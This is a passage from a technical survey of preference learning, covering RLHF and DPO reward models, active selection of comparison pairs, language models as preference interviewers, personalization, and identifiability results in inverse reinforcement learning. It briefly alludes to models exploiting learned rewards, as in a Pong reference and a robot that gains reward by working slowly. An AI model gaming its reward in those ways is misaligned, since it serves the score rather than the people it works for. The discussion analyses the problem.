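Developers of language models adopted the loss almost unchanged. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The reward network is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of the next word. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original version.

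*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from 2023, removes the separate reward network. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, show how this works for sequences of actions. As in GLADIUS, the reward of each step follows from Q, so the Bradley–Terry loss can train Q directly. (They also penalise large rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes Q but not the predicted answers.) For a single response to a prompt, their method reduces to DPO, in which the reward of response y to prompt x is

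λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, and λ sets how strongly training holds the new model π close to it. A response has a high reward if training has made it more likely. With λ = 0.1, fitting an 80% preference between two responses means changing their relative probability by a factor of about a million. Over 300 words, this requires a change of only about 5% per word.

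Developers have often dropped the interactive part. They sample pairs of responses from one or more models, pay many annotators to compare them, and train on the finished dataset. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this training wastes expensive human answers because it can't adapt its exploration to the enormous space of possible texts. It also risks repeating what happened in Pong, because the dataset contains no judgements about the new kinds of response the model learns to write.

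The estimate also now describes a group of annotators instead of one person. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a standard reward network gives short answers the higher score, and a model that maximises this score writes short answers for everyone.

The score also doesn't show how divided people are. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a network of this kind can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the network learns a gap of zero, just as it would if nobody cared. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these numbers, so they add rough labels for whether a response passes each of two quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds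 are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Its mean and standard deviation must then both be 1. On four datasets with many split votes, their network worked better than the standard model.

That variance measures how much people differ, and more answers won't reduce it. To choose its questions, a learner needs a measure of the uncertainty that more answers can reduce. Disagreement within an ensemble is such a measure, because it reflects what the networks haven't learned yet.

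In return, developers can collect answers from thousands of annotators in parallel and use one file of those answers to train many models. The same network can score essays, computer code and solutions to maths problems without anyone listing what makes each of them good.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Several teams have recently gone back to choosing which questions to ask. The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared reward model picked the pair on which its predictions varied most. In one example, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

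With fewer than 20,000 answers, this system matched one that had learned from a fixed set of 200,000. The researchers project that at a million answers it would need only a thousandth as many as the other system, but they extended the curves well beyond the data to get that figure.

Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The new system also updated the reward network and the language model after every 64 answers, and a small change to the training rule stopped performance from collapsing. A version with these changes that compared two randomly chosen responses out of the sixteen already did much better than training on the fixed set. Choosing the pairs by disagreement improved the results further. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the answers, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

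In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) on pairs of answers from the current model, again with other models as judges, including three versions of GPT-5. Their selection rule first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. It did not consistently beat choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

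Gemma-2B was the exception. When it was trained to be harmless on random pairs, some runs badly damaged its general abilities, with average losses of about 10 and 12 points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges. It lost almost nothing when trained on pairs chosen by the selection rule. The study tested only one such rule, so a better one might still help.

Rules differ a great deal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules on the same prompts, with responses from 30 models and a language model as the judge. The researchers used the set of pairs from each rule to fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows six of the rules. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers ignore differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second.

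| How the rule picks a pair | Gain of fine-tuned model | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that are probably good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's response against a small model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

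For fine-tuning, the rule that selected the most uncertain comparisons did worse than chance. With the two rules that selected for a large gap in quality, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random pairs.

The rule in the last row assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better responses than one with 0.6 billion, and involves no questions. It had the highest fine-tuning score, although it did much worse with two other training algorithms. The fine-tuning benchmarks cover things like maths and following instructions, and it seems a model can improve on them a lot without learning anything new about what people want.

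Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give nearly the opposite advice and recommend asking about close calls. Suppose the learner estimates the gap in one pair as 2, give or take 1.5, and in another as 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but the winner is already clear. The second gap could be on either side of zero, so the learner should ask about that pair. In an example with d independent pairs, all easy except one with a small gap ε, a rule based only on precision needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their rules also beat earlier ones on real preference data.

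Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, favour pairs with moderate differences in reward that also cover many kinds of response. They report that choosing pairs this way works better than other selection methods across several open models.

Much of this conflict arises because the answers are used for different purposes. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair, so an answer they can already predict doesn't help them. In fine-tuning, the pair itself serves as an example of what to write and what to avoid, so a clear contrast helps even when the answer is predictable. This can't be the whole explanation, since Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps and gained nothing. Their pairs came from a single model, though, so the gaps may have been too small to help.

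A selection rule that works well with one model can also work poorly with another. In *ActiveDPO*'s (2025) experiments, one earlier rule did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2. These experiments, too, used a reward model in place of people. Such experiments measure how many answers a rule saves, but a simulated judge doesn't get tired or confused by close calls, and people's limited attention could change which rule is best.

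### Language models as interviewers

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while someone who says "I never read about sport" settles thousands of comparisons at once. To get answers like this, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) interview people. In each interview, GPT-4 either made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions.

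The 388 participants each worked on one of three tasks. The system had to predict which online articles they would want to read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. Each interview lasted five minutes. Instead of being interviewed, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in the article task only, labelled examples from an existing collection.

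Afterwards, everyone answered a set of test questions. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each one. The main measure was how much more probability it gave to the person's real answers than it had before the interview. The researchers calculated this for every minute of the interview, so a method scored higher if it produced the same improvement sooner.

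On this measure, interviews beat written paragraphs in 7 of 10 settings. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for the moral questions. Open-ended questions worked especially well for articles, where they clearly beat labelling examples. People generally found interviews less demanding than writing.

In the email task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People may not know their own rule until they see a case that breaks the one they stated, and an interviewer can supply such cases.

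GPT-4 had no explicit measure of its own uncertainty, and it asked informative questions only to the extent that the prompt told it to. Later evidence suggests that prompting alone isn't reliable. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 leading models on 10 tasks in which they had to discover how a simulated user wanted something explained. In 29% of cases, a simple attempt to personalise the answer made it suit the user less well than a generic answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) is more positive, finding that models can generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, though success varied a lot with the task. GPT-4o was both the user and the judge in that paper's tests.

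One remedy is to have the language model write the questions and use a Bayesian calculation to choose among them. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early system, PEBOL, which uses a separate language tool to judge whether a user's statements imply that they would like an item. PEBOL then uses methods from Bayesian optimisation to guide the next question.

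*BED-LLM* (2025) uses information gain to choose questions about films, and represents a user's taste as a paragraph of text. In tests with 200 simulated users, it led to better film recommendations than prompting the model to ask good questions or choosing questions by the uncertainty of the answer alone. Prompting came closer to matching it here than in twenty questions, where the answers are clearer.

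The calculation can also happen during training. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026), a language model learns to imitate a Bayesian agent that chooses the questions with the highest information gain. The tasks were puzzles, not preference problems, and the skill did not carry over to a puzzle left out of training. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, and that skill did carry over to new shopping and recommendation tasks. Their models didn't have to choose what to ask, which may be harder to learn than making predictions.

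### Inferring preferences from edits and past conversations

An assistant often has evidence of a user's preferences before it asks anything. If the user rewrites its draft, the two versions form a comparison that could be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. The assistant chose one of the options, as in elicitation, but the user made the change for their own reasons. A draft that the user leaves alone is harder to interpret. If the effort of editing lowers the user's utility by 1 unit, they will keep a draft that is 0.9 units worse than what they would have written. A learner that interprets this as approval will overrate the draft.

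Past conversations contain more evidence, but models have trouble using it. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could infer preferences that users had revealed only indirectly. Versions of GPT-5 got 40% to 55% right. Accuracy fell when a preference had changed or went against the stereotype for that kind of person, which suggests that the models were partly guessing from what similar people like. Newer models may well do better. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) has since tested a wider range of models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on following users' preferences through long histories padded with unrelated sessions.

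Remembering a preference can also do harm if a model brings it up where it is irrelevant, such as mentioning that a user is vegetarian when they ask for a hiking route. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that models have difficulty ignoring irrelevant preferences. With several preferences in memory, they were about 40% worse than people at judging which ones applied. More capable models were worse at ignoring the irrelevant ones.

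A network trained on one user's data can do better than a general model given only a description of the user. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) compared the two on LaMP-4, a benchmark for writing news headlines in a particular author's style. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, read a description of the author and compared pairs of candidate headlines. It picked the one closer to the author's own headline 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. When each method picked the best of 30 candidates, the general model's choices matched the author's wording 1.3% better than random choices did, while those of a reward model trained for individual users matched it 15.5% better. Overlap in wording is only a rough measure of what an author would like. A larger judge might also do better, although a GPT model that scored the headlines one at a time did worse than random.

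These results don't show whether an assistant should ask or infer, because the studies used different users, tasks and scores. Many used simulated users, whose preferences someone had written down in advance. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) makes the case for testing with real people. It describes a research assistant that writes a profile of each user and tailors its reports to that profile. Feedback from users revealed problems such as the assistant overstating what applied to them. Giving the model more examples of users' judgements did little to improve its predictions.

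## What each kind of data reveals when the person fits the model

Theory gives a cleaner comparison of watching and asking than experiments have, at least for the ideal case where the learner has unlimited data and the person chooses exactly as the choice model describes. If the learner still can't work something out in that case, the limit comes from the kind of data, and neither more data of that kind nor a better algorithm will help.

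### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f. If the person's reward function is r, then f(r) is everything a learner could find out from unlimited data of that kind, such as the probability of each action in each state. A purpose is another function g, and g(r) is the result the learner needs, such as the best policy. The source suffices for the purpose if, for all reward functions r₁ and r₂,

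f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

So the learner doesn't have to find the true reward function, as long as all the reward functions that fit the data serve the purpose equally well.

The commuter pays a 4-dollar toll on 73% of mornings, and every value she could place on a minute that fits this behaviour is above 40 cents. An assistant that only has to choose her road at that toll can therefore use any of these values. It can't do so at a toll of 5.50 dollars, because some of them make the free road the better choice and others the toll road.

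### Two rooms and a door

Sequences of actions bring a kind of ambiguity that a single choice doesn't have. Suppose a person in room A can stay there, for a reward of 0.5 a step, or go through a door to room B, for a reward of 0. Once in B, she gets a reward of 1 each step and never leaves. Her discount factor is 0.9.

Being in B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so going is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying for one step and then going is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. With softmax choice and β = 1, she goes 60% of the time.

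A different reward function could give 0.5 for staying, 9 for going and 0 for each step in B. Going is again worth 9, and staying is again worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. A woman with these rewards enjoys walking through the door and gets nothing from the room behind it, but she also goes 60% of the time. An observer therefore couldn't tell which of the two reward functions a woman has, however long he watched her.

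The rival comes from potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the best policy. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and defines

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 0 at A and 10 at B. Entering B adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and each step in B subtracts 10 − 9 = 1.

Over a fragment, the potentials of all the states in the middle cancel. When transitions are certain, as they are here, a fragment that runs from s₀ to sₙ has the return

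G′ = G + γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping also lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The gaps between these values don't change, and the softmax formula depends only on those gaps. Kang gives a short proof that the same holds for the maximum entropy version of softmax choice.

Softmax behaviour leaves nothing else open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove for the maximum entropy version that we can assign any value V(s) we like to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

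r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Behaviour therefore determines the reward function once we know how good each state is for the person, but it gives no direct information about how good those states are. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

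In the example, write x for the reward of staying, y for going and z for a step in B. Going is worth y + 9z, and staying for one step first is worth x + 0.9(y + 9z). Her choices show that the gap is 0.4, which gives

y + 9z = 10x + 4.

That is one equation for three rewards. The true rewards (0.5, 0, 1) satisfy it, and so do the rival ones (0.5, 9, 0).

A perfect fit to behaviour is no evidence that a learner has found what the person wants, because a reward function that fits is easy to find. Setting every V(s) to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula and taking β = 1 leaves r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator. It reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, but it treats every state as equally good for her, so the future never affects her choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward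 function to represent the whole set of reward functions that fit, then adds a constraint to single out one member.

### Locking the door

An assistant that learned the rival reward would do no harm while the door is open, because both rewards have the same best policy. Suppose someone locks the door, so that pushing it leaves the person in A. Her true reward is 0 for pushing and 0.5 for staying, so she should stay, which is worth 5 in total. Under the rival reward each push earns 9, so the assistant would have her push the door forever, and her true total would be 0 instead of 5.

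The learner makes this mistake only if it attaches the reward to the action. If it attached the reward of 9 to arriving in B instead, pushing a locked door would earn nothing. But nobody in the original environment ever pushed the door and stayed in A, so the learner has no reason from the data to prefer this second reading.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They let rewards depend on the next state as well as the action, and consider a new environment in which some actions have different transition probabilities. Whatever expected rewards one chooses for those actions, some reward function produces them in the new environment and still fits all the old behaviour. They conclude that behaviour in one environment is too ambiguous to guarantee good results in another.

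### What different data leave open

Perfect behaviour leaves more open than softmax behaviour. If the person always takes the best action, the observer of the two rooms learns only that going beats staying, which means y + 9z > 10x. This is also true of someone who loses 1,000 for each step in A and feels nothing about the door or room B. In general, a reward function r′ has the same best actions as r if there is a function Ψ with

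r′(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are best under r and for no others. Ψ plays the part of a value function that the best actions achieve and all others fall short of. An observer of a perfect person also sees nothing of what she would do in the states she avoids, which leaves the rewards there even less certain.

Comparisons of fragments can distinguish the true reward from the rival. Suppose the learner asks the person which is better, one step in B or one step of staying in A. The true returns are 1 and 0.5, so with β = 1 the person picks B 62% of the time. Under the rival, the returns are 0 and 0.5, and she would pick B 38% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that can occur.

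Their proof lets the learner compare fragments of any length, including an empty one with a return of zero, which sets the zero point. If both fragments always have the same number of steps, adding 1 to the reward of every step does not change any answer. The extra reward makes no difference in the two rooms, where the process never ends, but it could matter for a robot that stops when it finishes its task, because the robot would collect more reward by working slowly.

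Questions about whole trajectories from A can't distinguish the true reward from the rival. Over an endless trajectory, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, which leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). Every trajectory that starts in A therefore changes by the same amount, which is zero here. Going at once is worth 9 under both reward functions, going after one step is worth 8.6, and never going is worth 5. When all trajectories start in the same state, these questions leave open exactly the same set of rewards as softmax behaviour. A trajectory that starts in B would distinguish the two reward functions, since it is worth 10 under the true reward and 0 under the rival.

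So asking questions doesn't automatically reveal more than observing behaviour. The question about single steps works because it separates the reward for being in B from the reward for getting there, and a person who starts in A never faces a choice that separates the two.

A learner can also ask about lotteries, such as whether the person would prefer an even chance of two trajectories or a third trajectory for certain. If she always picks the option with the higher expected return, her answers determine the returns up to scale and an added constant, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed for utilities in general.

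The table summarises Skalse and colleagues' results for steps that the person can reach, assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action. E is the average over next states. "Level shaping" means potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state.

| Data | Reward functions r′ that fit as well as r | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
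| Perfect behaviour | Any with the same best actions: r′ + γ E[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for those actions | Yes |
| Softmax behaviour | Potential shaping: r′ = r + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only r itself | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Level shaping | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least r′ = c r with c > 0; in some environments, any r′ that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
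| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least c r and level shaping; the exact set is unknown | Not always |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries | Exactly c r and level shaping | Yes |

These results assume that the learner knows β. If it doesn't, the noisy data don't determine the scale of the rewards either. The results for behaviour also assume that the learner knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often just assume a discount factor.

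When rewards also depend on the next state, behaviour fails to reveal one more thing. Someone who takes a train that is sometimes late shows how much she values the journey on average, but not how much of that value she loses when the train is late. The learner can ask her to compare a late journey with a punctual one.

### Why a person's mistakes are informative

The table contains a surprise. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward function completely, while comparisons without any errors don't. The reason is that the size of a preference shows up in how often the person contradicts it. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

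G(1) − G(2) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that she prefers fragment 1 to fragment 2. If she picks a step in B over a step of staying 62% of the time, the gap is 0.5. Someone who never makes a mistake picks B every time, whether the gap is 0.5 or 500.

A learner can recover some of the sizes from error-free answers by varying the lengths of the fragments. The person prefers one step in B to two steps of staying (1 against 0.95), but prefers three steps of staying to one step in B (1.36 against 1), so a step in B must be worth between 1.9 and 2.71 times as much as a step of staying. How precisely the learner can recover the sizes depends on which fragments the environment allows, so the table gives only a range for this kind of data.

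If the learner has little more than a ranking, it can choose wrongly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 5 and some unknown amount above 5. A gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst is worth 4 if the best outcome is worth 10, and 8 if it is worth 20. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the gamble is better than a sure 5 only in the second.

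Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a person presses the wrong button on 10% of questions, no matter how much better one fragment is than the other, her errors give no information about the size of that difference.

Two models can disagree about the relative sizes of gaps even if errors become rarer in both as the gap grows. If the person picks the better option 73% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another, the second gap is 6.9 times the first under the Bradley–Terry model and 5.0 times under the probit model. Unlimited data on these two pairs would not show which model is right. Inferring gaps from softmax behaviour has the same weakness, since the observer of the two rooms gets the gap of 0.4 from the 60% only by assuming the softmax formula.

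The sizes also become uncertain if the amount of noise can differ between options, as in Fang and colleagues' model, because doubling both the average rewards and the noise leaves every probability unchanged.

Allowing more kinds of answer does not always solve the problem. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that two trajectories are equally good, or that they can't be compared because each is better in a different respect. Their model gives each trajectory a separate utility for each objective. The probability of each answer depends only on the sum and spread of the differences in utility between the two trajectories.

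With three objectives, the sum and spread of the differences don't determine the difference on each objective. Suppose one trajectory beats another by 3 on the first objective and ties on the other two. The model gives the same probabilities if the differences are 2.73, 1 and −0.73, because both sets add up to 3 and have the same spread. In the first case the winner is at least as good on every objective, but in the second it is worse on the third. A designer who wants to avoid making any objective worse would need to know which case applies.

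### Known rewards

Economists often deal with the ambiguity of behaviour by using an anchor action with a known reward, as GLADIUS does. Kang explains that in Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the researcher can look up what a new one costs.

We write a₀ for the anchor action and assume the maximum entropy version of softmax choice with β = 1.

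1. The choice probabilities give the gap in value between each action and the anchor: Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s).
2. The value of each state satisfies V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′). Only V is unknown, and these linear equations have exactly one solution.
3. V and the gaps together give Q for every action, and r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

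The term −log π(a₀ | s) in step 2 is large when the person rarely takes the anchor action. This makes sense because someone who rarely picks an option of known value must have a better option available.

In the two rooms, the observer needs to know one reward in A and one in B. If the reward is 0.5 for staying and 1 for a step in B, then y = 10 × 0.5 + 4 − 9 = 0, which is correct. But B offers only one action, so the observer has assumed the whole reward for being there. If the observer instead sets that reward to zero, as researchers often do with an anchor, the equation gives y = 9. This is the rival reward, which leads to the advice to keep pushing a locked door.

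Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Both are right about different uses of the model. Any anchor will do for describing how the person acts in the environment where we observed her, but the reward it assumes has to be true if we want to predict what she will do when that environment changes.

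Some researchers also restrict the form of the reward function by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Kang explains that this assumption fixes the reward up to a constant if the person's actions affect where she goes in sufficiently different ways. In the two rooms, the assumption would mean that x = y, which gives z = x + 0.44 instead of the true x + 0.5. The observer would then predict that she doesn't care whether she stays or pushes a locked door, although she would actually stay 62% of the time.

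Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each moment can have its own potential. They give an efficient algorithm that is guaranteed to find a reward function that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. Preferring simple explanations is sensible, but a person's tastes may change more often than the simplest explanation implies.

### A second environment

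Watching the person behind the locked door as well as the open one removes nearly all the ambiguity. When the door is locked, staying and pushing both leave her in A, so the future is the same and the gap between them is just x − y. She stays 62% of the time, so x − y = 0.5. Combining this with y + 9z = 10x + 4 gives

y = x − 0.5 and z = x + 0.5.

Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it doesn't affect her choices. Under the rival reward she would push the locked door more than 99.9% of the time, so a few observations would rule it out.

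Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Suppose two environments have transition probabilities T₁ and T₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Behaviour in both fixes the reward up to a constant if the equations

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′), for every s and a,

hold only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is a change that would be invisible in one of the environments, so the condition rules out any change that is invisible in both, apart from adding a constant. For the two rooms, the equation for staying gives w₁(A) = w₂(A). The one for going then gives w₁(A) = w₁(B), so w₁ is constant and the condition holds.

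Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a check a computer can run. They put the equations into a matrix with a row for each state and action and two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent rows, is one less than the number of columns. The two rooms meet this condition, with three independent rows and four columns.

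In practice the check can give the wrong answer, because a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank. Cao and colleagues also warn that two environments may satisfy the condition so narrowly that small errors in the data cause large errors in the inferred reward.

The second environment can be the same as the first except for the person's patience. Suppose someone with the same rewards has a discount factor of 0.5. Going now and staying for one step first are both worth 1 to her, so she goes half the time. This gives y + z = 2x, which, with the first person's equation, leads to the same solution as before. But the observer has to know each person's discount factor and that the two have the same tastes, which is hard to establish with real people.

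A deadline can also let the observer recover the differences between her rewards. If the person knows that only one step is left, she compares 0.5 for staying with 0 for going, so she stays 62% of the time. With two steps left, staying twice is worth 0.95 and going is worth 0.9, so she stays 51% of the time. These two percentages again give y = x − 0.5 and z = x + 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove that watching her over d + 1 steps or more is enough in any environment where the results of actions don't depend on chance and she can remain in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps. Their result assumes that her rewards don't change and that the observer knows what the end is worth to her.

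Some rewards remain hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend only on a part of the state that changes on its own, such as the weather. Suppose someone gets an extra reward of 3 from every sunny day, whatever she does. Since she can't make the sun shine, the bonus adds the same amount to every plan and never affects a choice. But the observer could ask her whether she likes sunny days.

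### Purposes and predictions that survive

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner only needs to find the best policy in the environment where it collected its data. Of the sources in the table, only noiseless comparisons can fail to identify that policy. Predicting how often the person will take each action also requires the sizes of the gaps, which softmax behaviour can reveal but perfect behaviour can't.

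Softmax behaviour alone is not enough to judge how well off the person is. Starting in B is worth 10 to her and starting in A is worth 9, but under the rival reward, B is worth 0. An assistant that could move her directly to B should do so, but if it had learned the rival reward, it would leave her in A.

Behaviour can determine some predictions about changes even though it doesn't determine the reward function. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions it determines for a broad class of changes, including changes to the options people have. The simplest case is a known amount added to the reward of some action. Suppose someone pays the person in A an extra 1 for each step she stays. Staying for good is then worth 15 and going is worth 9 under both the true reward and the rival, so both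 predict that she will mostly stay. They agree because adding the same amount to two reward functions that differ by shaping leaves them differing by the same shaping, and the transition probabilities haven't changed. A new toll is such a change, provided the learner knows how much reward a dollar is worth to the driver. For the same reason, the two reward functions also give the same predictions when an option is taken away.

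A learner that adopts the rival can make wrong predictions when rewards change in proportion. If B becomes half as pleasant, each step there gives a reward of 0.5, so going is worth 4.5 and the person does better to stay in A for good, which is worth 5. Under the rival, B's reward is 0 and halving it changes nothing, so going is still worth 9 and the learner wrongly predicts that she will usually leave.

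Finding the best policy after the transition probabilities change, as when the door is locked, generally requires data from more than one environment, but not always enough to identify the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward function that fits behaviour in two environments also leads to the best policy in a third. For example, if a person can't affect the weather in any of the three environments, her liking for sunny days makes no difference to the best policy in the third. It would matter a great deal if an assistant were helping her choose which city to live in.

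Questions can cover changes that haven't happened yet. Skalse and colleagues' result for fragments applies only to steps that are possible in the current environment, and she can't push a locked door while the door is open. Pushing it might annoy her, which would make the reward lower than the 0 she gets for walking through. The learner could describe the locked door and ask how she would feel about pushing it, whereas an observer would have to wait until someone locked it.

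## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

With the right choice model and unlimited data, a learner can recover most of what it needs. But people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge their chances, and no choice model describes all of this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can't separate the choice model from the preferences, so a learner can't solve the problem by estimating both from the same data.

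### Any preference can explain any behaviour

They call the map from a reward function to a policy a *planner*. It contains everything about how a person turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. A learner that sees a policy π looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Three such pairs exist for every policy:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero everywhere;
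- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a woman in room A always goes through the door to room B. She may like room B, but she may also be someone who would go there regardless of what she wanted, who enjoys each thing she does for its own sake, or who hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. All these explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that believed the last one would keep her in room A.

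A planner that ignores the reward function fits the data whatever the reward function is, so observation can't rule out any reward function. For any policy an assistant then follows, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half the largest regret possible.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown. Watching the woman behind a locked door as well as an open one determined her rewards up to a constant only because the observer assumed softmax choice in both cases. Without a known planner, the locked door adds more actions to explain, and a reward of 1 for whatever she does there explains them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation adds nothing.

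Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three pairs above needs only a few lines of code beyond that program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

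They argue that a sensible pair is longer because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate this effect from how much each buyer likes chocolate.

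Even with the sensible pair of planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, and the behaviour stays the same. This adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from what they dread.

### Testing the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, choosing the simplest pair would select it. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, take little code. This seems fair, since a language that didn't meet this condition would probably have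 the desired answer built into it.

The weaker step is the claim that the sensible pair is longer, which they argue for informally and label a conjecture. If someone's behaviour comes from a compact set of wants and a compact way of planning, the shortest program for π may be one that runs the true planner on the true rewards. The sensible pair would then tie with the other three, which still gives the learner no reason to choose it.

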